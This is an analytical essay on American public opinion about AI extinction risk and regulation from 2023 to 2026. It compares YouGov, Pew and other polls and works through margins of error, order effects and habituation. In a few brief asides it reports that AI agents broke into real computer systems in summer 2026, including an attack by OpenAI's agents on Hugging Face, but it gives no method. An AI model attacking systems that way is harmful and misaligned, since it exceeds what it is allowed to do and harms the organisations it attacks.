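# Public opinion on AI extinction risk and regulation, 2023 to 2026

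## How repeated polls can show whether the public got used to AI

Since spring 2023, pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans whether they fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity and whether the government should regulate AI. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and in March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of certain large AI systems. In early April, 46% of the 20,810 American adults polled by the British firm YouGov said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction.

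Companies have since released one stronger system after another, and pollsters have kept asking the public about AI. Their results could show that concern fell because people saw release after release pass without a disaster, that it held at its early level, or that it rose as the systems grew more capable. Support for regulation could also have fallen, held steady or risen, and it may not have moved the same way as concern.

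To tell these apart, an analyst needs answers to the same question, asked in the same way, at several dates. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) describes long-run, comparable opinion data on AI as rare, since most surveys record opinion at only one date.

### What habituation predicts

The level of concern is the share of people who say they are worried on a given date. The reaction is the change in that share when a new system appears. Habituation, a term from psychology, means a weakening reaction to repeated events of the same kind. The reaction can weaken whether the level of concern is high or low. For example, someone who jumps at the first firework and ignores the tenth may still think fireworks are dangerous.

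Concern about AI can stay high even as the public reacts less to each new release. As a made-up example, suppose 38% of the public worries about AI before the first of four releases, which add 8, 4, 2 and 1 points in turn. The level rises to 46%, 50%, 52% and 53%, and then stays there. An analyst who saw only the last three figures would correctly report that concern was nearly steady, although each release had added half as much worry as the one before. If the added worry also faded between releases, the level would fall back and the public would seem to be losing its fear. Concern can also hold steady without habituation, because everyone open to the worry may already have it, or newly worried people may replace others whom daily use has reassured.

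If the public got used to new AI systems, polls taken shortly before and after each release should show smaller jumps in opinion for later releases than for earlier ones of similar importance. A 2026 release that moved opinion as much as a comparable 2023 release would be evidence against habituation. The public should still react to a different kind of event, because psychologists treat the return of a response to a new stimulus as a sign of habituation rather than fatigue. A jump in concern after AI agents broke into real computer systems in the summer of 2026 would therefore be consistent with the public having stopped reacting to product launches.

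People with more exposure to AI were more worried about extinction, at least early on. In a second poll of April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were worried, against 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, YouGov found that 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were worried, against 36% of everyone. This counts against the idea that familiarity by itself calms people, but it is weak evidence on habituation. Age complicates the comparison, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned in 2023, against 30% of those 65 and over. Comparing users with non-users on a single date also cannot show whether anyone's reaction weakened.

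### The releases

The polls span several dozen notable launches. These are the ones that recur most in accounts of the period:

- November 2022: ChatGPT, from OpenAI
- March 2023: GPT-4, OpenAI's much stronger successor to the model behind ChatGPT
- May 2024: GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles speech and images as well as text
- September 2024: o1, first released as a preview, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before it answers
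- January 2025: DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese company that anyone could download
- August 2025: GPT-5, from OpenAI
- Spring 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic
- September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI

The launches were unevenly spaced, with fourteen months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o but only four between o1 and R1. No pollster timed its surveys to them, which limits how closely anyone can match a change in opinion to a particular launch.

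### Questions and samples

A wave is one round of a repeated survey, and a trend question is one that the same pollster asks in the same words in more than one wave. YouGov has a trend question on how concerned people are about the possibility "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", which it put to 1,989 adults on 20 November 2023 (YouGov, 2023). Extinction concern is the share of respondents who answer "very" or "somewhat" concerned, or the nearest equivalent in another poll.

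Small differences in wording are easy to miss. In another survey, YouGov asked about the danger that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. That figure does not belong on a chart of answers to the AI question. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) measures the growth of concern from 37% in 2021. But a footnote in the full results (Pew Research Center, 2026) shows that the 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and opened with a sentence explaining what they do, so on a strict reading Pew's trend starts in December 2022.

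The questions asked just before can also shift answers, which survey researchers call an order effect. In a December 2008 example from Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 88% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when Pew had just asked them about President Bush's performance, compared with 78% when it had not. Pollsters tracking a trend therefore also have to keep the surrounding questions similar.

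Critics suspected that the earlier questions in YouGov's first poll, in April 2023, had primed people's answers about extinction. The extinction question followed one on whether AI would overtake human intelligence and another that quoted the open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens a few days later. It dropped the intelligence question, moved the letter to a later place, listed eight other possible causes of extinction beside AI, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was again 46%. The effects of these changes could in principle have cancelled out, and a sample of 1,000 was too small to detect a shift of three or four points. Still, a large order effect seems unlikely for this question.

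In the same poll, YouGov randomly assigned respondents to one of three wordings of a question about the proposed pause, and support was 57%, 61% and 60%. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but with about 330 people per version, only differences of at least seven or eight points would stand out from chance. The version that repeated the original wording drew 61% support, down from 69% in the first poll only days earlier. That drop is probably larger than chance would produce. It may have occurred because the question appeared in a different part of the survey or because news of the letter had faded.

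Poll trends also depend on how the pollster chooses respondents. In a repeated cross-section, the pollster draws a new sample for each wave, so the results show change in the population but not in individuals. Support could stay at 40% even if many people changed their minds in both directions. A probability panel is a standing group of respondents recruited by random selection. Pew's American Trends Panel, for example, recruits through random sampling of home addresses, which gives nearly all American adults a chance of selection (Pew Research Center, 2025). An opt-in panel, such as YouGov's, consists of volunteers, and the pollster weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age, education and past vote. PBS relays a caution from Pew that such samples may not resemble the larger population.

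Polls of volunteers can still measure a trend. If volunteers are always somewhat more anxious about AI than other people, every wave is too high by a similar amount and the change between waves is still right. This assumes that both the bias and the weighting stay the same. YouGov weighted its April 2023 sample to 33% Democrats and 28% Republicans, and its late-2024 sample to 31% and 32%. This difference would hardly have mattered in 2023, when liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) were about equally concerned. It could matter more now, as YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the two groups at 61% and 44%. With that gap, moving four points of the sample from one group to the other would shift the total by about 0.7 points. That shift is small compared with sampling error, but unlike sampling error it would not average out over repeated polls.

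The answer format can affect results more than any of this. A forced choice makes respondents pick one of two stated positions. Pollsters like the format because some people tend to agree with whatever single statement they hear. In September 2026 the news outlet Politico used it to ask about a pause. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish newspaper report on the poll, 48% chose the position that AI was already good enough and that developers should suspend work on it to reduce the risks, while 31% chose the position that work should continue because advanced AI could bring important benefits. Later that month Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options on pace instead of two. In that poll, 30% chose to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, and 47%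 chose to slow down. Much of the apparent support for a pause may come from people who would choose a slowdown if the poll offered one.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, which can differ greatly from how worried they say they are when a pollster raises it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, taken from 29 May to 3 June. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Habituation could reduce salience without changing how worried people say they are, since they might keep telling pollsters they are worried while thinking about AI less.

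### Telling a change from noise

A poll's margin of error is the range around its figure that would contain the true value 95 times in 100 if sampling chance were the only source of error. For a share p in a sample of n people, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3 percentage points when n is 1,000 and p is near one half. Weighting makes an estimate less precise than its sample size suggests. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sampling method increase the variance, and Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* cautions that a pollster who leaves it out overstates the poll's precision.

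A change between two waves carries the error of both. Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, gives the standard error of the difference between two independent samples:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The 95% margin of error for the change between two polls is 1.96 times the standard error of the change. If both polls have the same margin, the margin for the change is 1.41 times that of either poll. A design effect of d multiplies the margin by √d.

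Take YouGov's extinction question first. YouGov found 36% concerned among 1,110 adult citizens between 27 November and 3 December 2024. YouGov (2025) found 43% among 1,112 between 27 and 30 June. The rise is 7 points, and the standard error is

√( 0.36 × 0.64/1,110 + 0.43 × 0.57/1,112 ) = 0.0207

The margin is therefore 4.1 points, or 5.0 with a design effect of 1.5. YouGov's stated margin of about 4 points per poll implies a somewhat larger design effect, since sample size alone would give 2.9. Two margins of 4 combine to √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 points, still below the 7-point rise. The rise is probably real, although the published shares are rounded and the true gap between the samples could be little more than 6 points. A March 2025 wave also gave a figure of 37%, which supports this reading by showing that the low figure of the previous winter was not an outlier.

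Pew's question gives a different verdict. The share more concerned than excited was 50% in June 2025, when Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults, and 52% in June 2026, when Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488. The standard error is

√( 0.50 × 0.50/5,023 + 0.52 × 0.48/3,488 ) = 0.0110

and the margin is 2.2 points before any design effect. Pew states a margin of 1.8 points for the 2026 wave, which implies a design effect of about 1.2 and stretches the margin for the change to 2.4. A rise of 2 points is within the noise.

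Pew draws its waves from one panel, so some people probably answered both times, and the formula for independent samples then overstates the margin of error. If 2,000 people had answered twice, with a correlation of 0.5 between their answers, the margin would fall from 2.4 to roughly 2.1 points, which is so close to the observed 2-point rise that nobody should insist there was no rise. Even with the wider margin, a rise within the margin of error may still be real. The data fit anything from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 4.4, which leaves almost no room for a decline in concern over that year.

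The more polls a series contains, the more likely it is to show an apparent change that is due to chance. Even if opinion hasn't changed, about one comparison in twenty will be statistically significant at the 95% level, and the chance of at least one such result in ten independent comparisons is about 40%. Pew Research Center recommends waiting to see whether a surprising result recurs in later surveys, and giving more weight to a gradual pattern over several polls than to a difference between any two.

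Habituation is even harder to detect, because it requires comparing two changes in opinion. To show that the public reacted less to one release than to an earlier one, an analyst needs a wave before and after each release, and the sampling errors of all four waves combine. With 1,100 people per wave, shares near 40% and a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error on the difference between the two reactions is about 7 points. So if GPT-4 had raised concern by 8 points and a later model by 3, polls of YouGov's usual size could not establish that the reaction had shrunk. Samples of 4,000 with Pew's smaller design effect would reduce the margin to about 3.4 points, but Pew asks its question about once a year, and several releases fall between waves.

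### Why the polls do not form one line

Each series has few waves, but pooling different pollsters' results into a single curve would be misleading because their questions differ. Three polls from about four weeks in autumn 2026 show the problem. In Politico's poll, conducted by the London firm Public First, 63% of Americans said they think AI could destroy humanity one day, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The Quinnipiac University Poll found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival. In October, a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos found that 33% saw a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A single curve through these results would show fear rising by 10 points and then falling by 40.

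The figures count different things:

| Poll | Date | Who counts toward the share | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov | June 2025 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| The Argument, in Jain | May–June 2026 | Think human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% |
| Politico, in Common Dreams | September 2026 | See at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
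| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | October 2026 | See a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

"Concerned" describes a feeling, and people can be concerned about something they think is improbable. "At least a moderate risk" is an estimate of danger, but it sets a low bar. "More concerned than excited" compares worry with enthusiasm and doesn't mention extinction, so it also counts people who fear for their jobs and never think about extinction.

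Much of the spread among the autumn polls comes from which answers each headline counts. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks Politico's 63% into 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Without the moderate group, the figure is 37%, close to the 38% who told Quinnipiac they were "very concerned" and the 33% who told Ipsos the risk was high. The questions and samples differ, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it makes a sudden swing in opinion look much less plausible than the headline figures do.

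Polls with similar wording are also hard to compare. In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered voters said extinction because of AI was likely. But in a YouGov survey for Yahoo in autumn 2025, reported by Android Central, 53% of Americans said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. That is also 10 points higher than the result of YouGov's own trend question in June 2025. Other polls from autumn 2026 used measures with no equivalent in the table. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In an AP-NORC poll, covered by the Los Angeles Times in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast.

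A high figure is also not evidence of a rise. In the release that reported the 73% figure, Quinnipiac University Poll repeated a question from March on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm was 53%, little changed from six months earlier.

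## YouGov's question on AI ending the human race

YouGov's extinction question directly measures whether Americans lost their fear of AI, because it is about the worst outcome and its wording has hardly changed. The only visible change is from "AI" in 2023 to "artificial intelligence (AI)" by 2026. Concern fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% at the end of 2024, then rose to 45% by spring 2026.

| Field dates | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
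| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The first wave, by YouGov (2023), is by far the most precise because of its large sample. YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November with a tenth as many people. The spring 2026 wave, reported in YouGov's *AI* (2026), found 45%, which is not statistically distinguishable from the original 46% because the margin of error on the difference is nearly 4 points.

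The share of people who were not sure fell from 13% in April 2023 to 11% that November, then rose to 18% by spring 2026. Among people who gave an opinion, the concerned share was 53% in April 2023, 48% that November and 54% in spring 2026. By this measure too, concern in 2026 was about where it started.

YouGov published another wave in September 2026. Its summary gives results by ideology but no national total, so the wave is not in the table and is discussed below with an estimate.

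### Why the figure fell by late 2024

Three points of the ten-point fall came between April and November 2023, and seven came over the following year. The three-point drop is doubtful because it only just reaches the margin of error of 2.8 points (assuming a design effect of 1.5). The seven-point drop is well outside its margin of about 4.4 points, but the table has no reading between November 2023 and November 2024, so that drop can't be tied to a month, let alone to a particular release.

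Some of the fall might come from how YouGov ran the polls. Besides the suspected order effect in the first wave, YouGov switched from sampling all adults in the early waves to sampling adult citizens in the later ones.

YouGov's follow-up poll of 7 to 11 April 2023 is a good test of both suspicions, because YouGov changed the lead-in and switched to adult citizens at the same time. The result was again 46%, so any combined effect of these changes was probably smaller than the poll's sampling error of 3 to 4 points. That leaves at least six of the ten points unexplained. The firm Conjointly also asked the question in its own poll and got similar results.

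The follow-up didn't isolate the effect of the new lead-in, though, because its other changes could have offset that effect. It began by asking how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years. It then skipped the question about concern for the 10% of respondents who had called extinction by AI impossible. This filter could only have lowered the result or left it unchanged. The list of other causes could have raised or lowered it, since a question about nuclear weapons might make people gloomier or make AI seem minor by comparison.

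Switching from all adults to citizens has very little effect on its own, because non-citizens are roughly 8% of American adults. If concern was 46% among all adults and 45% among citizens, it must have been about 58% among non-citizens. For the switch to lower the result by three points, about 80% of non-citizens would have had to be concerned. It could not account for the full ten-point drop, which would require more than 100%.

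Answers to a second YouGov trend question are evidence against another possible explanation, that its panel became calmer about AI in general, for instance because different people joined. YouGov has asked American workers whether they worry about losing their job, hours or pay because of AI, and 35% were worried in July 2023, 35% in March 2024 and 34% in August 2024. This worry stayed flat over much of the period in which extinction concern fell. The comparison is imperfect because the question covers only workers and a much more ordinary fear.

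Taken together, these checks suggest that most of the fall was real and that survey method explains less than half of it.

The recovery is easier to trust because the 2024, June 2025 and 2026 waves all sampled adult citizens. YouGov also asked about the same specific harms, such as deepfakes and dependence on technology, in March and June 2025, so new, worrying questions probably didn't cause the rise from 37% to 43% between those months.

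The lead-in to the 2026 wave was not neutral either. The published questionnaire put the extinction question last of 30 items, after questions about whether AI will become more intelligent than people, fifteen possible harms, AI consciousness, content that encourages self-harm, and military AI making decisions about deadly force. If the lead-in is a reason to discount the 46% of April 2023, it is also a reason to discount the 45% of 2026.

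### Liberals became more worried and conservatives did not

Liberals and conservatives have diverged on this question since 2023, which the national total does not show. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned.

The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be noise. If about 300 liberals answered in each year, which is typical for a poll of 1,100, the margin of error on the change is about 10 points. For conservatives the margin is about 9 points, so the data fit anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 8.

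The two groups also allow a rough estimate of the national total. Suppose liberals are 28% of adult citizens and conservatives 34%, with moderates and people unsure of their ideology making up the other 38%. If m is the percentage concerned in that middle group, the national figure is

0.28 × 61 + 0.34 × 44 + 0.38 × m = 32 + 0.38m

In spring 2026, 38% of political independents were concerned. If the middle group matched them, the national total in September 2026 would be about 46%, and if half of the middle group was concerned, it would be 51%. The total would be below the spring's 45% only if fewer than about 34% of the middle group were concerned. So concern in September was probably at least as high as in April 2023, although this depends on assumed group sizes.

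The 2023 baseline may be from November rather than April. Liberals and conservatives were both below April's national figure of 46%, so moderates would have had to be at about 50% to produce it. The numbers fit November's 43% better. If the baseline is from November, part of the rise among liberals may be a return to their April level.

Pew found a similar shift with its broader question on concern and excitement about AI. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) reports that concern among liberal Democrats rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026. YouGov found almost the same increase among liberals, and Pew used a probability panel. Concern fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans and did not change significantly among moderates in either party. Pew finished its survey before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging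 Face in July 2026, so liberals' answers to Pew's question had already shifted by then.

Concern differs less by party than by ideology, since both parties contain moderates. In YouGov's spring 2026 wave, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned about extinction. The 4-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is well within sampling error for groups of 362 and 309 people.

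By September the party gap looked wide in some polls and narrow in others. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, against 29% of Republicans. But in a CBS News/YouGov poll taken the same week, views on AI did not closely follow partisanship. One possible reason is that the share answering "very serious" reflects how strongly people feel, and Democrats and Republicans can differ a lot in that even if similar shares of each are at least somewhat worried.

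### The age gap closed

The pattern of concern by age changed as much as the pattern by ideology, though the national total does not show it. In the April 2023 follow-up, 60% of people under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. YouGov had also found a strong age effect in the first wave. In the spring 2026 wave, the figures were 43% for people under 30 and 44% for those 65 and over.

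The fall of 17 points among the young and the rise of 14 among the old are both larger than sampling error would usually produce. The margin of error for each change is around 11 points, assuming about 200 people per age group in 2023. Despite the fall, few people under 30 dismissed the idea outright in 2026. Only 8% were "not at all" concerned, the lowest share of any age group, while 27% were "not very concerned" and 22% were "not sure".

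This is the closest thing in the series to evidence that familiarity with AI reduced people's fear of it. Young adults use AI more than older people do. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August 2025 survey of 1,122 adult citizens, 21% of those under 30 said they never used AI tools, compared with 41% of those 65 and over. If regular use makes extinction seem less plausible, fear should fall first among the young.

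This comparison of young adults in 2023 and 2026 is weak evidence of a change in opinion, because it uses only one poll from each year and the two polls asked the question in different settings. In the 2023 follow-up, young adults were also more worried than older ones about asteroids, alien invasion and several other causes on the list, so their 60% may partly reflect worry about extinction in general. The under-30 group also included some different people by 2026. Pew, which asked a broader question, has reported that young adults are growing warier of AI. They could fear AI's effects on their lives more while fearing extinction less, but a single YouGov wave can't establish that this happened.

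### What people mean by "concerned"

Soon after the first wave, a commenter in the forum thread *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* considered YouGov a reputable pollster but thought the question's wording had "unfortunate features which likely bias the results", because "how concerned" can be read in two ways. Some people may answer how worried they are after taking into account how unlikely extinction is, while others may answer how bad it would be if it happened.

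Two people could both put the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and still answer differently. One might answer "not at all concerned" because the chance is so small, while the other might answer "very concerned" because everyone on Earth would die. Only the second person would count toward the 46%. This difference matters less for ordinary risks, where the harm is limited. Extinction is as large a harm as there can be, so people who answer based on how bad the outcome would be could raise the figure a lot.

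The April 2023 follow-up lets one check this, since YouGov asked about likelihood as well as concern:

| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

For AI, the two shares are nearly equal. If many people had called themselves concerned about something they thought very unlikely, the share concerned should have been clearly higher than the share who thought it likely. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because similar totals could come from different people. Answers to the two questions did differ for an act of God, but in the opposite direction, with many people thinking it likely and not being concerned.

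The table also suggests a different problem: people readily say they are worried about a danger once it is named. A quarter of Americans said they were concerned about aliens ending the human race, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. Before naming any causes, YouGov had asked early in the same poll about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. That is lower than the 46% for AI alone, although anyone worried about AI ending humanity should also be worried about humanity ending. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more convincing than the general category it belongs to.

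A similar gap seems to have appeared in early 2026. YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, which would include AI and could include nuclear weapons, and 41% were concerned. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned about AI. The 41% appears to come from YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), which had 2,177 respondents. With samples of these sizes, a 4-point gap could be chance, though it runs in the same direction as in 2023. On the technology question, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned, a wider party split than on the AI question.

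Far fewer people name AI when they have to choose between dangers. In August 2025, another survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three causes most likely to wipe out humanity. Nuclear war was picked by 55%, climate change by 34%, a pandemic by 26%, a meteor or asteroid by 22%, and robots or AI by 16%. Two months earlier, 43% had been concerned about extinction by AI, so most people who worry about it apparently don't see AI as one of the leading threats.

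The three-choice limit can lower the figure for AI, because a respondent who has used all three choices can't add it. Among Democrats, 12% picked AI and 56% picked climate change, compared with 18% and 12% of Republicans. Democrats may have picked AI less often just because many of them used one of their choices on climate change.

The 46% and 45% figures are closer to the share of Americans who will express worry about extinction when a pollster raises it than to the share who expect AI to kill everyone. The Argument's 2026 poll, in which about a quarter of registered voters thought extinction likely, is a better guide to how many people expect it.

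The ambiguity has less effect on the change over time. If the same proportion of people read "concerned" as "how bad would it be" in every wave, it raises the figure by a similar amount each time, and the change between waves stays about the same. But that proportion may have changed. In spring 2023 the idea of extinction by AI was new to most people, and they may have reacted to the picture it brought to mind. Someone who has since used a chatbot for two years may be answering with a rough probability. That shift would lower the figure without anyone changing their mind about the danger. It could account for some of the fall to 36%, but not for the later rise.

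### AI's effect on society

YouGov also has a trend question on whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative. It has no extinction in it and names no particular harm, so the objections above don't apply. The answers became more negative during roughly the same months in which extinction concern recovered:

| Date | AI's effects on society will be negative | Concerned about extinction by AI |
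| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | 34% | 36% |
| March 2025 | 40% | 37% |
| April 2025 | 41% | – |
| June 2025 | 47% | 43% |
| August 2025 | 45% | – |
| Spring 2026 | 46% | 45% |

The 13-point rise in the negative share in the first half of 2025 is far outside sampling error. It also began before the rise in extinction concern. Between December and March, the negative share rose 6 points while extinction concern rose 1, which suggests people first became more pessimistic about AI's ordinary effects. But only three waves in that period included both questions, so the order might be due to chance.

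The two questions were in the same survey in June 2025, so a sample that happened to contain too many pessimists would have raised both figures. In August 2025, YouGov drew a separate sample and found 45% negative on the society question, so the June result for society was not a fluke. The August survey doesn't directly confirm the June result for extinction, but the 45% on the extinction question in spring 2026 does.

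After June 2025, the negative share stopped rising. In January 2026, YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) found that 26% expected positive effects, 18% expected neither positive nor negative effects, and the remaining 56% expected negative effects or were unsure. If 6% to 8% were unsure, as in the surveys before and after, the negative share was 48% to 50%. By spring it was 46%. These readings are within a few points of one another, even though GPT-5 came out during the same period.

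The steady overall figure may again hide a split by party. From August 2025 to spring 2026, the share expecting negative effects rose from 43% to 51% among Democrats and fell from 45% to 41% among Republicans. The party samples of 300 to 400 are too small to prove changes of this size, but the changes are in the same direction as the ideological split in the extinction series.

People were less negative about AI's effect on their own lives. In spring 2026, YouGov found that 28% expected it to be bad for them personally and 31% expected it to be good. Only 19% thought it would affect their own life a lot, while 61% thought so about society. Much of the worry in this series is therefore about other people or the country rather than respondents' own experience.

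More personal use of AI could reduce the share of people who expect it to be bad for society. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society and 27% expected it to be bad. Weekly users grew from 32% of the public then to 37% in spring 2026. If users and non-users had each kept their June 2025 views, that growth would have lowered the national share expecting AI to be bad by only about 1.5 points, too little for polls of this size to detect.

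## Pew's question on concern and excitement

Pew asks a broader question than YouGov and uses larger samples of randomly recruited people. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in every yearly survey since then, although some age groups and one party became more worried while others became less so.

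### The panel and the question

Pew recruits its panel at random, so people can't sign themselves up, but most of the people it approaches never take part. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a February 2026 wave, about 12% of the people approached had answered a recruitment survey, and 74% of those invited to join the panel had agreed. Of those who agreed, 40% were still active members, and 87% of the members sampled for the wave completed it. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall response rate of about 3% among the people Pew first approached.

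Pew therefore depends on weighting, as YouGov does. It matches its sample to the population on age, education and party, and also on voting in 2024, frequency of internet use and volunteer work. Internet use matters here because people who are rarely online have probably seen less of AI.

Pew's question lets people answer that they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. According to Pew Research Center's *Wave 195*, the order of the first two answers varies, but the third always comes last. Pew offers no "not sure" option, and about 1% of people leave the question blank.

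The answers show which feeling is stronger, but not how strong either one is. Someone who answered "equally" would still do so if their concern and excitement both doubled, and someone who went from mildly uneasy to terrified could answer "more concerned" both times.

Pew has kept the question's wording the same since 2022 but changed its lead-in. Pew Research Center's *Wave 132* (2023) shows that people first read that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. The published results for June 2026 list the concern question first, with no such sentence. The speech and picture examples are fairly harmless, so dropping them could have raised concern. The effect is probably small, since the 2021 and 2022 results differ by only one point despite a change to the question itself.

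### A single jump in 2023

| Field dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 7 November 2021 (different wording) | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12 to 18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July to 6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12 to 18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9 to 15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22 to 28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

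The December 2022 wave began twelve days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people could have used it for long, so its results approximate public opinion before ChatGPT. By the next wave, Microsoft had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and Google, Anthropic and Meta had released competing models.

Prominent warnings came in the same months. The open letter calling for a pause appeared in March 2023, and in May hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fox News reported that House Speaker Kevin McCarthy arranged AI briefings for members of Congress starting in April, and that in July the White House announced safety guidelines agreed with seven leading developers. Pew has no survey results between December and the end of July, so its data can't separate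 the effects of these events.

The 14-point jump is far too large to be sampling error, since Pew surveyed 11,201 people in the 2023 wave. Most of it came from a 10-point fall in the share who were equally concerned and excited, while the "more excited" share fell by 5 points. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* found a rise of 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and 19 points among those who had heard a little, so the jump was not limited to people who followed the subject closely.

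Some of the jump may reflect a change in what people thought AI was. One commentator told TechNewsWorld that earlier respondents had very different technologies in mind, and that nobody had been asking consumers about large language models. In February 2026, Pew asked for the first time what comes to mind when people think of AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, but there are no earlier figures to compare with these. If people in 2022 were picturing voice assistants, the jump was still a real change in opinion, but partly a first reaction to a new product.

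### The plateau after 2023

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely moved since 2023. The margin of error for the change from summer 2023 to June 2026 is about 2 points, so the true change was probably between a 2-point fall and a 2-point rise. By contrast, concern on YouGov's extinction question had fallen to 36% by late 2024, three months after Pew found 51% in August. Americans apparently became less worried about extinction for a time without becoming more comfortable with AI in general.

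A change in how Pew interviews people makes the plateau slightly harder to interpret. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023) describes a panel that answered only online, with Pew supplying tablets and internet connections to members who had none at home. Pew stopped surveying only online after June 2024, and some members have since answered by telephone. People may admit to less worry when speaking to a live interviewer. If one person in twenty answered by phone and the interviewer's presence made them 20 points less likely to choose "more concerned", the national figure would fall by 1 point, the same as the drop between 2023 and 2024.

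The switch in survey methods could hide a very small rise after 2023. It can't explain the jump from 2022 to 2023, because Pew conducted both waves online. Nor can it explain any change after August 2024, because all later waves used both methods.

Even *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), published on 29 October, drew on interviews Pew conducted in late June, before the attacks by AI agents. The plateau shows that concern held steady through three years of product releases, but not how people reacted to the attacks.

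### Young adults became more worried and people in their fifties less

The total stayed steady, but the percentages changed within age groups and parties. The table gives the percentage of each group that was more concerned than excited. Each party includes independents who lean toward it.

| Year | Under 30 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
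| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 49 | 56 |

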